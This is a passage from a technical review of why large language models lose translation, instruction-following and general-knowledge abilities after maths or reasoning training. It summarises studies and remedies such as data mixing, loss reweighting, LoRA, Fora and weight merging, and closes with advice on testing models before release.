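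Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) offer a general explanation for such cases in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. In the summary by Harmon and colleagues, the argument is that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces and leaves the underlying abilities in place. A simple formula shows how this could lower a score. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and possible tasks $t$,

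$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t).$$

The first factor is the chance that the model treats the prompt as task $t$, and the second is the chance that it then gives answer $y$. Suppose a model treats 98% of translation requests as translation and gets 90% of those right, for a success rate of 88%. If maths training cuts the 98% to 70%, the success rate falls to 63%, even though the model still gets 90% right when it treats the request as translation. The success rate also falls to 63% if training instead leaves the 98% unchanged and cuts the 90% to 64%.

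A plain prompt can't show whether the model is misreading the task or has had its ability to translate overwritten. Adding sample translations to the prompt would help distinguish the two, because they make the task obvious. The success rate would return to nearly 90% if the model had been misreading the task, but stay close to 63% if the ability had been overwritten.

The closest translation test to this one gave InstructGPT sample translations, which recovered little of its lost score. This suggests that its ability was overwritten, though flaws in the scoring may also have contributed to the result.

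### A repair experiment in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested whether a small change in the training data could undo a loss. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two generations of Nvidia's Nemotron to reason in Greek when the question is in Greek. Before training, the models reasoned mostly in English or in a mixture of languages. Afterwards, they reasoned in Greek on about 98% of Greek questions.

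The training was supervised fine-tuning on about 118,000 examples. Half contained written reasoning, with maths as the largest subject, and half were ordinary instructions and conversations. For the released models, the team also paired Greek problems with their English originals, so that the models would reason in the language of the question.

The experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so removing the added weights would restore the old model. While in place, the added weights can still change how the model uses its old knowledge. But LoRA tends to cause less forgetting than training all the weights, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of continued pretraining on a trillion tokens.

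To check for losses, the team ran nine multiple-choice tests in Greek and five in English, covering knowledge, reading and common sense. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Greek, before | Greek, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| Nemotron Nano | 48.6 | 52.4 | 78.4 | 76.4 |
| Nemotron Lightning | 57.5 | 59.2 | 82.0 | 80.9 |
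| GPT-OSS, first version | 61.2 | 53.9 | 75.7 | 68.0 |
| GPT-OSS, repaired version | 61.2 | 58.0 | 75.7 | 76.7 |

Only GPT-OSS lost much in both languages. It had also stopped reliably ending its answers with the line the prompt asked for, which was missing from 70% of its answers to a separate set of Greek reasoning problems. The team therefore added short examples, only 2% of the training mix, that contained no reasoning and ended with the requested line. The share of answers without that line fell to 26%, the Greek average recovered 4.1 of the 7.3 points it had lost, and the English average ended one point higher than it started.

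So few examples could hardly have retaught the model that much general knowledge, so overwriting probably didn't cause most of the loss. However, it is unclear how the team made the repaired version. They describe it as the same training mix plus the new examples, which may mean they started again from the original model. If so, the examples prevented the loss rather than reversing it.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the loss to how the model ends its answers, but that doesn't fit the tests very well, because the model writes no answers in them. The scoring program only compares the probabilities the model gives to the options, so a missing last line can't lower the score. The scores could still understate the model's ability, because a model that has learned to open with long reasoning might give distorted probabilities when it has to answer immediately, but the team did not test this.

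### What the remaining Greek gap may mean

The repaired model's Greek average is still 3.2 points below the original's, even with a large gain on HellaSwag, where the score rose from 42.9 to 52.1 in Greek and from 57.0 to 68.4 in English. Without HellaSwag, the repaired model is 4.7 points below the original in Greek and 1.6 below it in English, so English recovered less fully than its average suggests.

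The largest remaining loss is on a Greek translation of MMLU, where the score fell from 55.5 to 45.4. The English MMLU score also fell, from 70.8 to 65.8. These drops look more like lost factual knowledge than a formatting problem, since scores improved on both versions of HellaSwag, which use the same multiple-choice scoring.

Chance could explain some of the gap. When the team retrained one Qwen model, changing only the random seed, its average on their Greek reasoning problems varied by 7.7 points. They trained each version of GPT-OSS only once, so a difference of 3.2 points proves little by itself. But chance is a less likely explanation for all four models' results, because English MMLU scores also fell by 9.4 points for Nemotron Nano, 6.1 for Nemotron Lightning and 1.3 for Qwen.

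### Losses that disappeared on a second look

The trained models in the Greek study kept their common sense, though their long answers hid it. All 12 of the trained versions that the team compared did worse than the original on common-sense questions, by 3.0 points. When the team asked 300 of the same questions again and allowed only a letter as the answer, the trained models did 1.7 points better than the original.

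The team also had a language model judge whether GPT-OSS wrote grammatical Greek. Before training, 32 of 57 answers passed, and after training, 40 of 58 did. The first count after training was only 23, because the software had left a stray marker in front of otherwise correct answers and the judge had counted it as bad Greek. Someone testing translation could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the model had forgotten the language.

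A failed prompt is weak evidence that training has erased an ability. An early version of Qwen, trained to reason only in Greek, was given 1,000 Greek questions and told to reason in English, and it did so on none of them. But it reasoned in English 99.3% of the time when the questions were in English, so the ability was intact even though none of the instructions tried had brought it out.

Brief further training could also change such habits. The released Qwen model omitted the requested last line in 24.1% of its answers. After RL on 2,000 prompts, with rewards for correct answers, proper format and finishing in time, this fell to 2.5%. A control model trained with random rewards still omitted it in 22.1%.

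In one of the study's tests, the team gave earlier versions of the models 18 kinds of Greek language task, including translation, and had them answer without reasoning first. After training on reasoning examples alone, Qwen averaged 68.3%, compared with 68.0% for the original model, and GPT-OSS lost 1.6 points. GPT-OSS lost 9.0 points when the team added a second phase that included ordinary conversations, and its answers then contained English reasoning that the scoring program rejected. The team published no separate translation score, so translation may have worsened even where the averages barely changed.

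### Does thinking spoil the answer?

Asking a model to think before it answers can make it worse at following instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this in *When Thinking Fails* (2025) with IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. When they added a request to reason step by step, accuracy fell for 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%. Each model had the same weights in both conditions, so these losses can't have come from training overwriting the ability.

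Most of these were ordinary chat models that the team had only prompted to reason. The differences were much smaller for models with reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with its thinking mode on and 90.6% with it off, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% and DeepSeek-V3 85.2%. Reasoning training may keep a model's chain of thought from interfering with its answer.

When the team read the answers, they found that thinking helped with some rules, such as producing valid JSON (a data format) or using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simpler rule, such as a word limit. It also led models to add things nobody had asked for, such as English in an answer that was supposed to be entirely in a foreign language. That mistake would also spoil a translation.

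Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention, the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. Let $C$ be the tokens of the prompt that state the rules, $A$ the positions of the answer's tokens, and $a_j^{(t)}$ the attention to token $j$ at position $t$. For one layer of the model, the average attention to the rules is

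$$\beta = \frac{1}{|A|\,|C|}\sum_{t \in A}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(t)}.$$

In most cases, average attention to the rules was lower after a chain of thought. Part of this fall is expected because attention over all the earlier tokens adds up to 1. If it were spread evenly over 100 tokens, each would get 1%, and after another 400 tokens of thinking each would get 0.2%. A better clue comes from a small Qwen model, in which attention to the rules fell further when thinking had made the answer worse. This fits the idea that the answer gets worse because the model attends less to the request, but doesn't prove it.

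The team also trained a separate classifier for each model to decide when thinking would help. This raised Llama-3-8B's score from 59.0% to 69.7%. But for 10 of the 13 models with published figures, never asking for reasoning gave a better score than using the classifier. (The comparison is rough, because the team tested the classifiers on only half of the prompts.)

Thinking explains much less of the loss in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When not asked to reason, it scored 30.9% on IFEval, against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the best of the team's four remedies raised its score to 36.4%. The model may have had little instruction-following ability to lose, because it never received Qwen's general instruction training.

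### Switching thinking off in reasoning models

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with the chat models they came from, then varied how much the reasoning models thought. To switch thinking off, they inserted the marker that ends the chain of thought directly after the question. In another setting, GPT-4o summarised the reasoning model's chain of thought, and the reasoning model answered from that summary.

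The table shows two models derived from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last column gives the percentage of openly harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Thinking | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 67.1 | 77.3 | 95.0 |
| s1.1-32B | full | 43.8 | 37.3 | 49.4 |
| s1.1-32B | off | 48.4 | 42.3 | 64.8 |
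| s1.1-32B | summarised | 69.6 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| OpenThinker-32B | full | 58.1 | 54.2 | 46.0 |
| OpenThinker-32B | off | 44.4 | 37.3 | 88.5 |
| OpenThinker-32B | summarised | 60.4 | 47.9 | 65.0 |

(Two IFEval scores, 37.3 and 54.2, occur for both reasoning models, so there may be a copying error.)

Needless thinking is the explanation that best fits the refusal results. OpenThinker-32B refused fewer than half of the harmful requests when it thought first, but 88.5% when it answered immediately, close to the chat model's 95.0%, so training had not erased its ability to refuse. The effect was even larger when the harmful requests were disguised. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused 28.3% of these when it thought first and 89.1% when it didn't, while the chat model it came from refused 19.5%. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so these figures don't show whether skipping the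 thinking also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

The knowledge scores are harder to interpret. With its thoughts summarised by GPT-4o, s1.1-32B scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than the original chat model, so it can't have lost most of its knowledge. Perhaps its full chains of thought often ended without a usable answer. But GPT-4o is a strong model and may have corrected mistakes while summarising. Switching thinking off recovered only 4.6 of the 23.3 lost points, and it lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of the other four reasoning models in the experiment, which is unsurprising on questions that need several steps.

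Neither setting restored instruction-following. The best IFEval score for s1.1-32B was 54.2%, 23 points below the original, and OpenThinker-32B did worse with either change than with full thinking. Most of that loss must come from something other than the length of the chain of thought.

Zhao and colleagues also show that the failures can be small. In one example, a user asked for a reply ending in an exact phrase. R1-Distill-Llama-70B interpreted the request correctly and planned a sensible answer, but added an extra "the" to the last sentence. On a separate set of language-comprehension tasks, the same model scored 33.1%, against 43.8% for the chat model it came from. They attribute this drop, too, largely to overlooked instructions.

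The reasoning models did worse than the chat model on some prompts and better on others. In 17 of 20 comparisons, they thought longer on the prompts where they did worse. The exceptions include IFEval for both OpenThinker models. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful link between reasoning length and how well a model followed instructions. Even where a link exists, difficult prompts may cause both the long reasoning and the failures.

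### Questions that need no thought

Thinking often helps with exam questions, so they are a poor guide to simple language tasks. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 reasoning models on S1-Bench, a set of 422 very easy questions in English and Chinese. The set includes only questions that four small chat models answered correctly every time.

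Most of the larger models got around 99% or more right, so reasoning training did them no visible harm here. But the reasoning models were slow, averaging 578 tokens per answer compared with 42 for the small chat models. The difference was greatest for simple instructions in English, where the reasoning models wrote about 82 times as much. They often found a valid answer early and then kept looking for others.

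Some of the smaller models did worse. The table separates answers that were finished, meaning the model ended its thinking and then wrote some text, from answers that were also correct.

| Model | Finished properly | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| Nemotron-8B | 84.3% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 97.6% | 81.5% |

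When s1.1-7B finished an answer, it was almost always right, so nearly all of its failures were unfinished answers. The smallest DeepSeek model usually finished but still got about one question in six wrong. Some models also reached the right answer while thinking and then replaced it with a wrong one, which is consistent with thinking for longer than needed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may have caused catastrophic forgetting, because the three weakest models averaged 76.7% on knowledge questions, their worst category, and 88.1% on reasoning questions, their best. But they did not test the models these three came from, and a small maths model might have answered the same questions wrongly before it learned to reason at length.

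The smallest DeepSeek model became more accurate when it was trained to think more briefly, but less accurate when it was trained to skip thinking. Other researchers had used RL to train one version to reason more briefly, which cut its average answer from 489 to 185 tokens and raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 87.2%. Another version learned to skip thinking on 91% of the questions, and its accuracy fell to 60.1%. Both versions had gone through further training, so this isn't a clean test of thinking on and off. Qwen3 allows a clean test because the same model can answer with or without thinking. Its 1.7-billion-parameter model got about 98% right without thinking and 99% with it. Thinking made just as little difference to most Qwen3 translations.

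### Which explanation fits which loss

Misreading best explains sudden collapses, such as when a model scores near zero on one test and normally on a similar one. It also fits the solved-examples experiment, most of the GPT-OSS loss, and the SFT models that carried phrases from maths solutions into an email. In translation, the most likely signs of misreading are answers in the wrong language and remarks around an otherwise good translation.

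Needless thinking clearly explains the drop in refusals and some failures to follow instructions. It explains poor translations less well, since switching thinking off seldom improved them much. It also does not explain the unsupported facts in DeepSeek-R1's summaries very well, because DeepSeek-V3 did not add more of them when it worked from R1's reasoning.

Overwriting is the most plausible cause of losses that remain after examples and repairs, such as the lower MMLU scores in the Greek study and part of the forgetting in Qwen2.5-Math. If overwriting affects translation, errors should appear in vocabulary and grammar that are rare in maths texts, and in languages missing from the maths data. The same errors should occur however the prompt is worded.

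Whether the ability is erased or only harder to bring out makes little difference to the user. Someone who asks for a French translation usually sends one plain request, without sample translations, and may have no way to turn thinking off. If the model replies with an analysis of the sentence, the user has no translation, even if a better prompt would have produced one. A user who can't read French may not notice a bad translation. Even when the answer is right, several hundred tokens of unnecessary thinking make the user wait longer and may make them pay more.

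## How can the loss be prevented or repaired?

Mixing other data into the maths training is the best-supported way to prevent losses. Developers can also favour maths answers the model was already likely to produce, restrict how its weights change, or average the trained model with an earlier version. Few of these remedies have been tested on translation, and none appears to have been tested on summarisation after maths training.

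### Mixing in other data

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, Reynolds (2025) fine-tuned Flan-T5-Base, a small Google model with 250 million weights, on simple equations such as "Solve 24=1601c-1605c for c". Reynolds also trained some versions on sentence inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

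| Training data (maths : inference) | Maths accuracy | Inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Maths only | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Inference only | 1.6% | 86.9% |
| 1 : 1 | 12.0% | 86.2% |
| 3 : 1 | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 7 : 1 | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 15 : 1 | 11.7% | 83.8% |

When the model was trained on maths alone, its inference accuracy fell below 40% within 1,000 steps and ended at 16.5%. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid label. Training on the mixture with the smallest share of inference examples, 6.2%, prevented this collapse, though that share still amounted to roughly 79,000 examples over the whole run.

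Every mixture beat the original 81.0% because the mixed-in examples gave the model practice at the task being tested. Reynolds did not test a third task, so the result doesn't show that inference examples would protect translation, or that French examples would protect Swahili. Each set-up also ran only once, and the maths score is very low. A model that learned much more maths might forget more.

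Adding other data makes training longer. Reynolds kept the amount of maths constant, so the one-to-one mixture took twice as many steps as maths alone, and the 15-to-one mixture took only about 7% more.

For translation, the best evidence still comes from InstructGPT, where mixing pretraining text into RL recovered about 10 of the 15 BLEU points that the largest model had lost. DeepSeekMath's training mixture included 10% general web text, but its developers published no comparison with a model trained without it.

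Outsiders who lack a model's original training data can have the model write a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model of 205 million weights on general web text and then on mathematical web text. During the maths stage, they added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text:

$$L = L_{\text{maths}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}).$$

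Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the model's next-token probabilities before and during the maths stage, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Text sampled from the model itself worked about as well as real pretraining text, and both prevented nearly all the forgetting.

The method also worked on a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model wrote passages resembling web articles, stories and code. With the penalty applied to these passages, it learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, with almost no loss on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding ordinary next-token training on another developer's text instead made the model forget more than adding no text at all, so borrowed data can do harm if the model has to learn it as well.

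Text that the model writes itself probably contains few translations, especially into rare languages, so it may protect translation ability poorly. *Replay on Demand* (2026), a method for continued pretraining, has a similar limit. It adds more old data when the model's loss on that data rises, so it can respond only to damage that shows up as higher loss on the chosen data.

A model also needs spare capacity for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues found that a tiny model trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could not learn more Spanish without losing English, even with the penalty, but a version trained on 20 tokens per weight could. If every size of Qwen2.5 was trained on all 18 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-weight model had about 2,600 tokens per weight and the 1.5-billion-weight model had about 12,000. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math models may therefore be harder to protect.

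Mixing in old material can even help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which adding general text made the target data up to 2.06 times as efficient. In RL, the old material can be solutions that the model no longer finds. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that bringing these back raised Qwen3-8B-Base's final maths score by 6.9 points, though the experiment did not cover language tasks.

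### Favouring answers the model finds natural

FLOW, a method from Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, needs no old data. Before training, a program measures the starting model's loss $\ell_i$ on each maths example. The example then counts with the weight

$$w_i = \exp(-\ell_i/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the median loss. An example with half the median loss gets a weight of 0.61, one at the median 0.37, and one at three times the median only 0.05. Easy examples should pull the model less far from its starting point. The only extra cost is one pass through the data.

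The team trained two base models on 395,000 maths problems and compared FLOW with several alternatives. One alternative, the distance penalty, penalises changes that move the weights away from their original values. Another averages the weights from before and after training equally. MBPP is the set of short programming problems used for DeepSeekMath.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU | MBPP | GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B: MMLU | MBPP | GSM8K |
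|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.6 | 28.4 | 24.5 | 54.3 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 45.6 | 16.8 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 17.8 | 67.0 |
| FLOW | 49.3 | 26.8 | 62.6 | 51.9 | 36.0 | 65.6 |
| Distance penalty | 48.4 | 24.8 | 62.9 | 51.3 | 33.6 | 66.9 |
| LoRA | 44.3 | 25.8 | 60.4 | 51.0 | 34.0 | 63.8 |
| Weight averaging | 50.1 | 25.6 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 34.6 | 57.0 |

FLOW prevented most of the loss and lowered the GSM8K score by only about a point. But the simple distance penalty did nearly as well. FLOW's average lead over it was under one point for both models, counting a common-sense test that the table omits. FLOW also gives the least weight to the problems that are hardest for the model, which may be the ones a developer most wants it to learn. GSM8K's grade-school problems might not reveal that weakness.

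Instead of playing down unfamiliar answers, a developer can rewrite them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, used RL to train a copy of the model as a rewriter. It receives a problem and its worked solution and writes a new version. The new version earns a reward only if the final answer is correct and a language model judges the reasoning valid. It earns more if it differs in meaning from other rewrites of the same solution, and if the original model finds it likely, as measured by a low value of

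$$\ell(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $x$ the problem and $y$ the rewritten solution. Because $\pi_0$ is given only the problem, the score favours answers the model might have written on its own. The team then fine-tuned the original model on the rewrites, keeping the old solution wherever a rewrite failed the check.

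| Model | Tests | Start | Ordinary SFT | RL | SFT on rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Maths | 12.4 | 15.4 | 12.9 | 15.1 |
| | General | 27.3 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Maths | 18.9 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 21.1 |
| | General | 45.2 | 37.3 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Maths | 10.6 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 16.5 |
| | General | 40.5 | 32.8 | 36.3 | 37.6 |

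For Mistral, ordinary SFT cut the general average by 19% of its starting value, while SFT on rewritten answers cut it by 7%. For the two Llama models, rewriting preserved general ability about as well as RL, the less damaging method in most earlier comparisons, and improved maths more. The benefit seems to come from the rewritten answers' similarity to the model's own writing. When Wang and colleagues removed similarity from the reward, the general average of the 3-billion-weight Llama fell from 43.2 to 39.4.

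Training the rewriter for that model took 38 GPU-hours, compared with under 6 for the fine-tuning itself. The same rewriter also worked on logic and medical questions, so its training time would be spread over several uses. Nobody checked the judge's assessments of the reasoning against human assessments. The general tests were all exam-style questions, so they don't show whether a model fine-tuned on rewritten solutions still answers a translation request with a translation.

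### Restricting how the weights change

LoRA, the method used in the Greek study, adds to each frozen weight matrix $W_0$ a correction built from two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \gamma AB,$$

where $A$ has $r$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank $r$ of 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Developers adopted LoRA mainly to save memory, but such a limited correction might also preserve more of the model's behaviour.

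Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested this on Llama-2-7B, now an old model. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the harder ARC questions. After continued pretraining on code, a LoRA model of rank 256 scored 61.7% and a fully trained one 54.5%. After continued pretraining on mathematical web pages, the scores were almost equal, at 61.6% and 61.3%. The web pages caused little forgetting under either method, perhaps because they were largely English prose. But LoRA also learned less from them, with a best score of 20.3% on the maths benchmark GSM8K, against 29.3% with full training.

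Later results also show that LoRA's smaller correction doesn't guarantee that old skills survive. In the maths experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full training. In the comparison by Sanyal and colleagues, it reduced Llama's losses but left Gemma with a lower MMLU score than ordinary SFT did.

Fora instead restricts changes that would affect one chosen skill, and its developers tested it on translation. Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, first run translation inputs through the model and record the lists of numbers that each layer receives. They then find the directions $Q$ in which these lists vary most and restrict the weight change to

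$$\Delta W = P_U M (I - QQ^\top) + S.$$

Training can set $M$ freely. The factor $I - QQ^\top$ maps any input that lies entirely within the directions $Q$ to zero, so $M$ can't change the layer's output for that input. $P_U$ similarly protects the layer's strongest output directions, and $S$ is a small adjustable correction. The method requires source sentences but not their translations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a reference translation, and lower is better. A value of 4.35 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 23% on average. Qwen3-1.7B started at 4.35 and stayed there after learning GSM8K problems with Fora. When it learned to turn sentences into logical formulas, its perplexity rose only to 4.39. With a variant that protected the directions in which the weights were largest, regardless of the skill, perplexity rose to 4.86, which was no better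 than with unprotected training.

This is the most direct evidence that a remedy can protect translation during maths training, but it comes from one small model. Perplexity also misses some of the most likely failures, because it measures how well the model predicts a reference translation without having the model write one. A model could keep its perplexity of 4.35 and still answer a real translation request in the wrong language or with a page of reasoning.

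### Averaging the weights with an earlier model

Averaging is the cheapest repair, since it needs neither data nor further training. Harmon and colleagues combined the weights before and after training by the formula

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{post}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the earlier model's share. It did not reliably reduce forgetting. Blending even a little of the general base model into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made the coding model worse. A blend of OpenThinker3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. The older OpenThinker-7B was the one modest success, with a blend that did marginally better than the chat model on MMLU. The team did not try Qwen2.5-Math.

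Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a bad one because a network multiplies its weights together in successive layers. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn will multiply it by 6 whether the weights are 1 and 6 or 6 and 1. Averaging those two networks gives weights of 3.5 and 3.5, which multiply the input by 12.25.

This risk is greater when the two models are further apart. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models had drifted further than those in successful earlier studies. They also note that they averaged only two models at a time, while earlier studies often used eight or more. Sanyal and colleagues had better results after a much shorter run of fine-tuning. Their averaged models kept nearly all of their MMLU scores but did about 10 points worse on GSM8K than models trained with ordinary SFT.

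The share $\alpha$ also needs tuning. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) trains a reasoning model on general instructions, then merges it with the original reasoning model, using the largest share of the new weights that still preserves the reasoning behaviour. A developer could instead merge the earlier general model back into the reasoning model, using the largest share that keeps maths scores acceptable.

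### A clinical study without catastrophic forgetting

Averaging worked well in a study of medical models, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (November 2026). Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained eight Qwen chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, for one pass over 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. They then merged each trained model with its original chat model using SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of the straight line used in ordinary averaging. The proportions of the two models varied from layer to layer.

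On five general tests in German, every merged model's average score was at least as high as the original model's, and the team reports no catastrophic forgetting. (The published average for the original Qwen2.5 3B model is 41.8, but its five scores average 50.2, which is still below the merged model's 50.9.) The results before merging were worse, particularly on the German version of GSM8K.

| Model | Original | After medical text | After merging |
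|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.5 | 40.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.7 | 32.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

Seven of the eight models lost maths ability during the medical training, and merging restored most or all of it. Some merged models scored far above the original, which suggests the chat models had not shown their full ability on this test.

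Merging probably worked partly because the medical models had relatively little training. Qwen2.5-Math was trained on over a trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many, so its weights may have changed too much for a simple merge to work. Some of the medical models also learned little medicine, and a model that changes little forgets less. All the tests were in German, the language of the new training text, so they could have missed losses in other languages. None of them covered translation or summarisation.

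### What to test before release

After applying any of these remedies, a developer still needs to test the model on translation and summarisation. The model from before the maths training and the one due for release should translate the same sentences and summarise the same articles. The developer can then compare the outputs item by item and count how many got worse and how many got better, as Harmon and colleagues did with exam questions. None of the test items should come from the data mixed into training, and some should be in languages that the mixture left out. Otherwise the test may only confirm that a model keeps what it continues to practise, as in Reynolds's experiment.

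About 1,000 sentences per language pair would be enough to detect modest losses. Suppose 8% of translations go from acceptable to unacceptable and 5% go the other way, a net loss of 3 points. With 1,000 sentences, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100, the standard error is about 3.6 points, and chance could easily explain the difference.

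Both models should complete every test item twice, once with a plain request like those users send and once with a few sample translations or summaries in the prompt. If the new model does worse only on plain requests, adding a small share of short, direct answers to the training mix may fix that, as it did for GPT-OSS in Greek. If it does worse with both prompts, the developer has more reason to add translations to the training mix and repeat the maths training. For a reasoning model, another run with shorter thinking would show whether the chain of thought causes the loss.

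It makes sense to start testing during training. In Reynolds's experiment, most of the damage came within the first 1,000 steps, and checks on 1,000 examples every 500 steps were enough to reveal it. A developer who sees the damage early can change the training mixture before paying for the rest of the run.

Ratings by another language model are not enough on their own. When Doll and colleagues trained medical models, a judge model's preference for the new answers reached 90% of its final gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens. Accuracy on medical questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point, though with so few models the difference could be chance. The answers apparently began to sound medical before they became much more accurate. A translation can likewise read well and be wrong, so someone who knows both languages should read a sample of the new model's output, including sentences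 whose automatic scores did not change.
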